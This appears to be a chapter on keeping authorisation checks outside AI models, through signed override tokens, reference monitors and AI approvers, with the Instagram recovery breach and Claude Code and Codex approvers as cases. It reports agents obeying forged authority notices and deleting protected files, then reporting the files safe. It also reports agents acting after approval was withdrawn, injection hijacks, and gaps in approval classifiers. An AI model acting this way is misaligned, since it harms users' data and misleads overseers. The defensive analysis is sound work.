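If the hospital wants a spoken or typed code, the director should give it to a separate program that stores her code. That program can check the code, count failed attempts and report the result to the host without revealing the code to the model. Because the model never sees the code or decides whether she is the director, it can't leak the code or misjudge her identity. It can still ask what she needs and explain what will happen next.

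## Putting the authorisation check outside the model

A separate program that checks the director's code is of little use if the assistant can open the record without that check. The program that performs the action must also require proof of authority, whatever the assistant has concluded about the caller. Instagram's account recovery system lacked such a check in the spring of 2026, and intruders may have got into the accounts of as many as 20,225 people.

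### The Instagram breach

Instagram's owner, Meta, ran an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for users who couldn't get into their accounts. A user could ask it to email a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly verify that the address a person gave matched the one on the account. It sent reset links to unrelated addresses when it should have rejected the requests.

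Someone who opens a link in his own mailbox proves that he controls the mailbox, but not that he owns the Instagram account. The hospital would make the same mistake if it called the director back on a number the caller had just supplied.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April 2026 and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, more than six weeks later. They give a total of 20,225 people. As SecurityWeek explains, Meta counted users without two-factor login whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. The true number could be lower, because some of these people may have been the accounts' real owners using the tool as Meta intended.

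The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gives a larger figure because it counts the accounts that were attacked. According to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, which summarises that report, the attackers compromised roughly 20,000 of them.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

The first press reports described a chatbot that hackers had persuaded to hand over accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* relayed hackers' claims that they had asked the assistant to change the email address on well-known accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which the assistant linked a new address to an account and sent a one-time code to that address. In the same article, security researcher Ian Goldin compared AI assistants to human support staff, who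 can also be deceived by a plausible story.

In its letter, Meta instead blames a bug in a separate code path and says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but it made this statement to a regulator, and the videos don't contradict it. In both accounts, a person supplied a new address and the system accepted it without proof. The accounts differ on which part of the system should have refused it.

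If Meta relied on the assistant to judge who owned an account, it could train the assistant to be more suspicious. That would probably stop some attackers, but others could keep trying across millions of accounts. If the assistant only passed the address to a program that compared it with the one on file, this training would not help, because even a perfectly suspicious assistant would have relied on the same broken comparison. In either case, Meta needed a working comparison in code, which would have stopped the reset.

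The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* concludes instead that security depends on whether the AI agent can verify who is asking, and adds that a human agent would have done so. The allegations against Clorox's help desk suggest that human agents don't always verify callers either. A reset program that won't send a link to an unknown address protects the account even when an employee or a chatbot fails to verify the person asking.

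Reports also conflicted over whether the attackers had bypassed two-factor login. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* said they had, while the hackers behind the video said their method failed on accounts that used it, according to Krebs on Security. Meta's letter supports the hackers' account. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* suggests a source of the confusion, since attackers could request a password reset even for an account with two-factor login. They would still have needed the second factor to log in with the new password.

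The second factor seems more likely to have held than to have been defeated. If so, it worked because the recovery tool could replace the password but not the second factor. In the Clorox case, by contrast, the same help desk allegedly reset both. Had the attackers defeated the second factor, Meta's advice to turn it on would have been useless, and the company would have had to find and close the route that removed it.

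Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the attacks. It promised to fix the comparison before bringing the tool back. Android Authority reported that some developers claimed Meta had at first only removed a button from the app, leaving the underlying service still reachable. If so, the change hid the flaw without fixing it. The check has to be in the service that issues reset links, so that every reset request must pass the check.

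The repaired check will also reject some genuine owners. Someone who has lost access to the mailbox on file can't receive a link there, yet she is among those who most need a recovery tool. She needs another recovery method, such as a code she saved earlier.

### How an override token works

The hospital needs a way to tell the program that controls its records that a particular override is genuine. It can use an override token, a signed record of one approval that the assistant can carry but can't create or change. Suppose the medical director wants to send a patient's whole file to a transplant centre, which under the hospital's rules requires a second person:

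1. The director tells the assistant what she wants. The assistant drafts an order with the patient, the file and the recipient, but the draft has no force.
2. She logs in to a separate approval service with her hardware key. The service identifies her from the login and the staff register, and ignores whatever she told the assistant about her office.
3. The service shows her the exact command that the record system will run, and she confirms it.
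4. The service sends the same command to the duty manager, who logs in with his own key, checks the reason for the export and approves it. His approval creates the token, which contains the person, the action, the object, an expiry time and a single-use number. A cryptographic signature covers all five.
5. The assistant submits the command and the token to the reference monitor, which stands in front of the record system.
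6. The monitor checks the token against the command. If everything matches, it marks the number as used and runs the export. Otherwise it refuses.

Write *p* for the person, *a* for the action, *o* for the object, *e* for the expiry time and *n* for the single-use number. Let *U* be the set of numbers that the monitor has already seen used. When a command *c* arrives at time *t*, the monitor runs it only if all of these conditions hold:

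- The signature on (*p*, *a*, *o*, *e*, *n*) is valid and comes from someone who may approve this kind of order.
- The hospital's rules still allow *p* to order *a* on *o*.
- The action and object in *c* are exactly *a* and *o*.
- *t* < *e*.
- *n* ∉ *U*.

The monitor then adds *n* to *U*, so the same token fails the last condition if anyone presents it again.

| Field | In the hospital's token | What the monitor can refuse because of it |
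|---|---|---|
| Person | The director's entry in the staff register | An order from someone who has since lost the office |
| Action | Export once, to this transplant centre | The same export to another recipient |
| Object | This patient's file, in its current version | An export of another patient's file |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after approval | An export the following week |
| Single-use number | A fresh random number | A second export |

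Changing any field makes the signature invalid, and the assistant can't create a valid one because it has no signing key. If an impostor convinces the assistant that he is the director, the assistant can draft an order for him, but the real director and the duty manager still have to approve it.

The hospital must also choose between two kinds of signature. A shared-key code uses the same secret to create and check a token, so an intruder who takes over the monitor can also forge approvals. With a public-key signature, the approver's private key creates the token and the monitor needs only the public key to check it. The public-key method suits the hospital better because a reviewer can also tell which approver's key signed an order.

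The token has to describe the whole action. If it permitted an export without specifying the recipient, someone who controlled the assistant could send the file anywhere. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) ties permission to one action and leaves no details for the AI system to fill in later. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how eight agents store a user's approval for reuse. The agents keep only some of the details the user saw, so a stored approval can match a later action even if circumstances have changed.

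A token can also be stolen. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a monitor that accepts a token only from the program that received it. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in one test, but a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the identity of the program it was taken from, which the paper reports as a limit of the design. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles.

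Their simulation also shows how much narrow tokens can limit the damage from a hijacked agent. In an environment with 8,100 possible actions, the agent could perform all of them with a broad credential passed down from another agent, but only 1.5 on average with a token for its own task. The exact reduction depends on the invented environment, but a hospital could measure the same thing by counting how many records an assistant could open if an attacker controlled everything it wrote.

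### What the AI may still do

The assistant can still do useful work under this arrangement. It can ask the director which patient she means, notice that she hasn't named a recipient, and explain why an export needs a second person. It can find out who is on duty and send the order to the approval service. If the monitor refuses, the assistant can explain why and offer another route the rules allow, such as having the treating doctor read the record on a screen.

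It can also point out a danger, such as a locked home address in the record, and suggest leaving that page out of the export. The director would then have to approve a new command, since removing a page changes the object.

Like the telephone read-back, the approval service has to take its wording from the command itself. The assistant's explanation can appear next to the command as long as the approver can tell which text the system will run.

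### Testing the model and the monitor

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested how AI agents responded to forged notices of authority and whether a reference monitor could contain them. In one experiment, each agent had a tool for deleting files and a stored instruction to preserve a project directory. It then encountered a forged notice claiming authority for a clean-up. Leong used 50 wordings of the notice and obtained 14,294 valid trials from 29 endpoints, the addresses through which a provider offers its models.

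Three ways of scoring the same trials give very different results:

| What counts as carrying out the forged order | Average across endpoints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A command to delete that names the protected directory | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| The same, or a command to delete a directory that contains it | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
| Any command to delete | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

Leong fixed the strictest rule before collecting the data and chose the middle one after seeing the results, which would normally count against the middle rule. But deleting a directory usually destroys everything inside it, so under the strictest rule many agents counted as abstaining when their commands could have wiped out the protected files. For a hospital that wants to know how often it would lose a record, 12.9% is the more relevant figure. The deletion tool was simulated, so no agent destroyed anything.

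The agents' own reports of what they had done were unreliable. Leong had two AI judges read the agents' text from 1,647 trials in which the agent chose to delete a directory containing the protected one. In 62% of these trials, both judges found that the agent reported a deletion but also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

None of these percentages is a general failure rate for AI agents. Leong chose the endpoints because they were available, and the agents' standing instructions did not forbid deletion. In a separate experiment with new notices and an explicit ban, agents tried to delete the directory in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, and nearly all of these attempts came from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini.

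The percentages also don't isolate the effect of claimed authority. In another test, all ten endpoints often carried out a casual request from a colleague who gave a reason but claimed no special status. In a smaller experiment that came closer to a false override, a user asked an agent with read-only access to delete something. A stored note claiming that the agent's permissions had temporarily increased led to 53 deletion commands in 150 trials, 50 of them from GPT-4.1 mini. A note that gave only a practical reason for the deletion led to none. For GPT-4.1 mini at least, the false claim mattered because it appeared to lift a prohibition.

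Leong then put a monitor outside the model and ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the agent's host received an invalid record. These records were unsigned, signed with the wrong key, altered or too old, or they reused a number. The monitor rejected all 750 before any model read them.

In the remaining trials, the agents could act on real files in a closed test environment. They tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's scope, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 34 of them, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but contained a link to somewhere else. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed all 34, but Leong's monitor followed the link to the real location and refused the deletion. The hospital's monitor should likewise identify the record that a command will actually open, since a label such as "current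 patient" may point to a different file by the time the command runs.

This is good evidence that the checks worked as Leong had programmed them. It doesn't show that they would stop a determined attacker, because a program that compares signatures will reject a wrong one every time unless it has a bug. Leong did find one bug, which let a record dated ten minutes in the future pass the test for old records because the program calculated a negative age. Only someone with the signing key could have used this flaw, and Leong corrected it. The tests did not cover stolen keys, the withdrawal of permission, or changes between the check and the action.

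The monitor also has to let genuine orders through. Agents completed an authorised deletion in only 120 of 150 trials, mostly because a limit on the length of the model's output cut off some of Claude's commands. With a higher limit, the total rose to 144. In a hospital, the lower limit would have blocked some doctors who clearly had authority.

Leong's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody else has replicated its results. The October 2026 version withdraws the first version's main interpretation, that some models recognised a claim of authority as fabricated and obeyed it anyway. Leong had counted responses containing keywords such as "fabricated", including responses that reported no sign of fabrication. When two AI judges read 150 new responses from GPT-4.1 mini, one found a single response that treated the claim as fabricated, and the other found none. Leong also withdrew statements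 that vendors had received advance notice and that the code and data were public. These corrections don't affect the argument for an outside monitor, because it doesn't depend on whether a model recognises a fabricated claim.

### A valid token used for the wrong purpose

In another 42 of Leong's trials, the agent's host already had a valid token for deleting files in a temporary folder. A tool then sent a validly signed message requesting a deletion in that folder. Nobody wanted the deletion, but the monitor had no grounds to refuse it. The agents complied in 31 of these trials.

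This is the confused deputy problem again. The signature showed where the message came from, and the token showed that the agent could delete files in the folder, but neither showed that a person with authority wanted this deletion.

The hospital's token is narrower than Leong's, covering one file and one recipient rather than everything in a folder. The assistant can't use it to send a different file, even if a malicious document it reads while preparing the export contains instructions to do so. But narrower tokens require more approvals, and someone who has to approve dozens of commands during a shift may stop reading them.

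Even a perfectly narrow token can serve a bad purpose. If a caller deceives the director and the duty manager about the reason for the export, the command they approve will be exactly the one that runs, and the monitor can't detect the deception because every field is correct.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty when it decides who may use its models for computer security work. A request to find a weakness in software may look the same whether the person intends to repair or exploit it. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users can verify their identity and gain access for security work that its safeguards might otherwise restrict. They do this outside the conversation, so telling the model that they are security researchers isn't enough. Verified users must still follow OpenAI's usage rules.

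Such a programme is better than trusting a claim in the chat, because OpenAI can withdraw access from an account and a person who has given a real name has more to lose from misuse. But this access covers a category of work instead of a single action, so it is more like a role on the hospital's staff register than an override token. A verified researcher can still test a network without its owner's permission, or an intruder can take over the researcher's account. For the most dangerous tasks, the provider would also need evidence about the system the user wants to test, such as its owner's written consent.

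### Permission that lapses before the action

Suppose the duty manager approves the export at 2:00 and the assistant takes six minutes to assemble the file. At 2:04 he learns that the transplant centre has declined the patient, and he withdraws his approval. The signature is still valid, the token has four minutes left, and no one has used its number. If the monitor checks only those things, it will send the file at 2:06.

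The director may still have the general right to order exports, so checking her role won't reveal the problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that may place orders up to $10,000. Its standing permission can remain in force after someone withdraws approval for a particular order.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faulty approvals in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the flaws. In five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, a user might approve a script that someone then rewrote before the agent ran it. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered everything the product did. One product showed the user a command but hid some of the arguments it ran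 with.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice when they lost permission in the middle of a task. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner of a service withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions:

| Model | Unauthorised changes with no signal | With a notice | With a tool for checking the status |
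|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |

The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because the model checked it again after the change in 34 of the 36 runs. Sonnet did so in only 12. The models weren't always to blame when they had no signal, since their other tools couldn't reveal a withdrawn approval. But a hospital can't rely on every model to make an optional check at the right moment, and a notice may arrive after the model has sent its command. In the runs with a notice, Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, had already sent the command when the notice arrived in most cases where it made an unauthorised change.

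The remedy is to check permission in the same indivisible step as the action. If one database holds both the approval and the record, it can lock them, confirm that the approval is still in force, release the file and then unlock them, so nobody can withdraw the approval halfway through. The services made no unauthorised changes when Santos-Grueiro protected them this way. This result follows from the design and doesn't measure the models' behaviour. The protection added less than a thousandth of a second on average to an operation that took about a twentieth of a second.

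The hospital's approval service and record system are separate, so they can't share a lock so easily. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short reservation. Just before the export, the approval service confirms that the approval still holds and issues a second token for that exact action. The record system uses it up as it sends the file. If the reservation lasts for *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of the correct time, the longest possible gap between the reservation and the action is

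*τ* + 2*ε*.

With a 20-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, a withdrawal could go unnoticed for up to 22 seconds. The duty manager's approval can therefore last ten minutes, long enough to assemble the file, without leaving ten minutes in which he can't stop the export. A shorter reservation reduces the delay but is more likely to expire if the network is slow. A hospital that can't tolerate any delay needs a reservation that the approval service can cancel, or a way for both systems to complete the step together.

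The monitor also has to check that all the evidence belongs to the same approval. Suppose the duty manager approves version 7 of the patient's file. A nurse then adds the patient's new address, creating version 8. A second manager approves version 8 but withdraws her approval a minute later. If the monitor checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether anyone approved the current version, both checks pass, even though no approval still in force covers sending the new address. Santos-Grueiro's design requires a single approval to meet every condition, and the same rule would stop this export.

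A refusal at the last moment doesn't have to end the task. Santos-Grueiro gave coding agents permission to publish a repair to a live service, then withdrew it without telling them. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the protected service refused every attempt to publish to it. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test area, which its instructions and a separate permission allowed. In all 12 corresponding runs without the permission check, the agent changed the live service.

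Retries cause another problem with single-use tokens. The record system might send the file and then lose its connection before telling the assistant. If the assistant tries again, the monitor will correctly refuse the used number, but the director may conclude that the centre never received the file and order another export. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service can prevent a duplicate without reporting whether the original request succeeded. The hospital's monitor should store the outcome with the number and return that outcome if the assistant retries. The monitor can't undo the export if the approval was a mistake, because the transplant centre already has the file.

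## Using an AI approver to judge human consent

The hospital's monitor can match a command to a token exactly because a person has approved that specific command. A software agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and people don't want to sign a token for each one. The person in charge usually gives a short instruction in plain language and lets the agent choose the commands. A person or a program then has to decide whether the instruction covers each command.

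A person who is asked to approve every action develops approval fatigue, paying less attention after approving many routine requests. Doctors who see too many clinical alerts have the same problem. To reduce this fatigue, Anthropic and OpenAI offer a second model as the approver. It judges whether the user's messages authorise what the agent is about to do, but it assumes those messages come from the user and doesn't verify who is typing.

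The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code used to ask before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which more strongly suggests that they had.

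Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the version of 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The exception is the configuration for work covered by HIPAA, which still starts by asking the user.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

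Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the current order of checks, and the March post explains how the classifier works:

1. Claude Code compares the action with fixed rules that the user or the organisation has written. An "allow" or "deny" rule usually settles the matter, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review, apart from a few protected files. Programmers can inspect and reverse such edits later.
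3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first acts as a fast filter. It gives a one-word verdict under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers the same material again, and this time reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent proposes. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages, because the agent might argue that the user had already approved something. It also removes the results of the agent's commands, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

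The drawback of this protection is that if an agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the command results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the user's messages were withheld along with the agent's messages and the command results, the classifier missed the fewest such actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

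### Consent narrower than the action

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first set contained ordinary actions from its employees' work. The second contained overreaching actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained attempts to leak data, which Anthropic had artificially generated.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
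|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cut the ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. The 17% is about 9 actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That range assumes the 52 are typical, but they include only overreach that somebody noticed, and cases that nobody noticed may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

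In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook consent to something narrower for consent to the action. In Anthropic's example, a user says "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge one branch of a project's code into another. If the agent tidies the branch's history and then force-pushes it, the agent's version replaces the shared copy of the branch. Any work a colleague has added to the shared copy in the meantime disappears from the branch.

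The agent's action matches the classifier's rule against force-pushing. The classifier then checks for the user's consent and finds "clean up the PR", a genuine instruction from the right person about the right branch. But the user may only have wanted a clearer description or a stray file removed, neither of which requires a force-push. She may also have wanted the force-push, since some programmers tidy a branch this way. Her instruction doesn't make clear which she meant, and a wrong guess could erase a day of a colleague's work.

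Anthropic's configuration guide covers this case. It says a user's intent can lift a block on force-pushing only if her message directly and specifically describes the action. "Force-push this branch" meets that standard, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The misses are therefore failures to apply the rule. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

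Matching a command to an English sentence is harder than matching it to a token. The approver has to determine which actions the sentence covers, and it may accept a sentence that is only related to the command. It can also wrongly apply an earlier approval to a new command. A user who lets the agent force-push one branch in the morning hasn't given it permission to force-push another that afternoon.

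The hospital would face the same problem if the medical director told the assistant to "get this patient's file ready for the transplant centre" and the assistant sent it. She asked for the file and named the centre, but she didn't say to send anything. The assistant could resolve this in seconds by asking a question that names the action, such as "Send the whole file to the centre now?"

The rule about explicit intent also gives great weight to typed words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction was in the user's own input. That is reasonable if the user typed it. But if a colleague types at the director's unlocked screen, the classifier will take his words as her consent, so it can't replace authentication.

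### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's August post compares the classifier with human approvers. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command did not run even if approved. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

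The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. So both blocked 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and both missed 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
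| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943. That is only 6 more (0.6% of the total) than the classifier alone would have stopped, but 800 more than the person alone.

People helped even less than these separate catch rates suggest. If they had caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped 6, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others. Multiplying the separate failure rates would therefore overstate the protection, as it would for two codes sent to one phone.

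People also blocked fewer commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, although testers who worked through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in how quickly they clicked.

Anthropic makes the product and published the figures itself. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose company's database was at risk. The post also doesn't report how often either side blocked harmless commands in the study, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of mistaken blocks in the March data makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well by refusing too much, but those data came from different work.

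The study also provides little evidence about the mistake in the "clean up the PR" example. The researchers had substituted in the dangerous command, and an approver could reject it simply because it looked dangerous. A fair test of consent would use commands that are proper under one instruction and improper under another.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users did have something at stake, but they chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer work or better habits. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in general.

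### What other tests found

Anthropic warned in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that had a clear purpose but left the target, extent or risk unspecified, and judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something.

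Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. For example, the miss rate was 92.9% in clean-up tasks, where agents that couldn't find the usual command edited a file that recorded the system's state.

The 160 actions that did reach the classifier are a better test of its judgement. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block on these requests was no evidence that the user had withheld consent.

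Ji and colleagues note that this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also tested the April version of the classifier. Anthropic has since moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added many rules, so the current version may do better. The gap for file edits remains, although edits to a few protected files now go to the classifier. The hospital's monitor has no such gap, because it controls access to the records themselves.

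An AI approver may also know what a command is called without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard "clean" command. A file in each project defines what "clean" means, so the command deletes temporary files that the computer can rebuild in one project and the source code in another. A user who asked for the command by name agreed only to what she thought it would do.

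Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. Caper then gives a language model a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted. If the model classifies these effects as within the user's request, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code on two sets of tasks:

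| Share of tasks that ended in harm | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| 682 development tasks with a risk specific to each | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool the user asked for | 62.7% | 6.9% |

They replaced Anthropic's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results apply to the design of auto mode, not the product Anthropic ships. They also ran each task only once.

Each task with a hidden harm had a harmless twin, with the same request and command but safe code in the tool. An approver that read the whole conversation but received no report of effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Giving it a model's prediction of the effects didn't change that figure, but giving it a report of the observed effects cut it to 1.0%. The approver had refused safe commands because it couldn't tell them from dangerous ones, and stricter instructions wouldn't have helped.

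Anthropic has taken a smaller step in this direction. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code now checks for any and passes the result to the classifier. Neither arrangement can recall data once it has left the machine, which is why Wu and colleagues cut off the network. The hospital couldn't test an export by sending it, but it could assemble the file in an isolated area and list the contents, which would show the director that the file includes a locked home address.

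A hospital could test how well an approver judges consent with the method from *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which varies the authorisation while the operation stays the same. Its 40 test scenarios each come in four versions. On one set of 24 pairs, the small model Qwen3.5-9B judged both members correctly in only 4 pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. An approver that gives the same verdict on both members of such a pair is judging the operation without considering consent.

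### Hard denies and the ways round them

Anthropic divides the classifier's blocks into two kinds. A soft deny covers destructive actions such as force-pushing, and an exception or the user's explicit request can lift it. A hard deny applies whatever the user says. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and an organisation can add others.

A developer can't delete the organisation's soft denies but can add an exception that overrides one. A hard deny can't be overridden this way, although the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule in settings that the organisation controls. Claude Code applies such a rule before the classifier runs, and applies it even in the mode that skips all other checks.

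A limit stated only in conversation is weaker still. If the user says "don't push until I've reviewed this", the classifier will block pushes even where its rules would allow them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if the shortened version omits her message, the limit is lost.

A hard deny restricts the agent in auto mode, but the user can still switch to another mode or type the command herself. She can't change the mode by asking Claude in the chat, so an attacker can't change it by planting a request in a file. The most permissive mode skips nearly every check. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines, the user has to enable it when she starts the session, and an administrator can forbid it.

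These exits make sense on a programmer's own computer, where she could have done the same thing without an agent. The hospital's records are different, because the director has no general right to export a file by hand when the gatekeeper refuses. Unless the record system applies the same rule to people and programs, a hard deny there would only lead the director to export the file another way.

Manual approval was much weaker in practice than in principle, and many users had already switched it off when auto mode replaced it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

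Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on and restores them afterwards. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's tests to run, stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive option through without the classifier's review, and offers a setting that suspends all such rules for shell commands.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. The classifier mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance. They usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems or that the agent keeps trying something improper. Twenty blocks in a session are weaker evidence of either problem, because about 5,000 harmless actions would produce that many by chance.

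The limit also matters because the agent can look for another route after each refusal. As with guesses at a secret phrase, each attempt raises the chance that one will succeed. Anthropic's March post said that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit. The current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent continues, which gives it more attempts.

The user may not be much of a safeguard when the decision returns to her. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions overreach, and the classifier blocks 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks are then mistakes, and the user learns to approve blocked actions without scrutiny, like the agent at the voice check's fallback desk. She has one advantage over the paid testers, since a prompt after several refusals is unusual enough to attract her attention.

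### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar approver for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, where the computer restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the approver considers only requests to go beyond those limits or to use a tool that needs approval. The sandbox remains in place while the approver makes decisions that a person would otherwise make.

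| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most commands, and edits outside the project | Actions that already need approval |
| The agent's messages and command results | Left out | Included, apart from hidden reasoning |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 in a turn, then the turn ends |

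The reviewer in Codex can therefore see where a job number came from and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. But it also reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written to influence it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't authorised.

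In an illustration using 10,000 actions at OpenAI, the sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the denied cases, and the other 3 stopped for a person, compared with 720 under manual approval.

In their tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved, and it denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. If the users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, some of their approvals were mistakes, and agreeing with those doesn't count in the reviewer's favor. The 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 83% catch rate implied by Anthropic's figure for auto mode, because the two companies tested different actions and Anthropic's were real.

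Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack both agents through planted instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without an approver, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference between the companies' results therefore came from how well the agents themselves resisted the attacks, and in this test Auto-review lowered the success rate much more than auto mode did. The test left out safeguards built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result.

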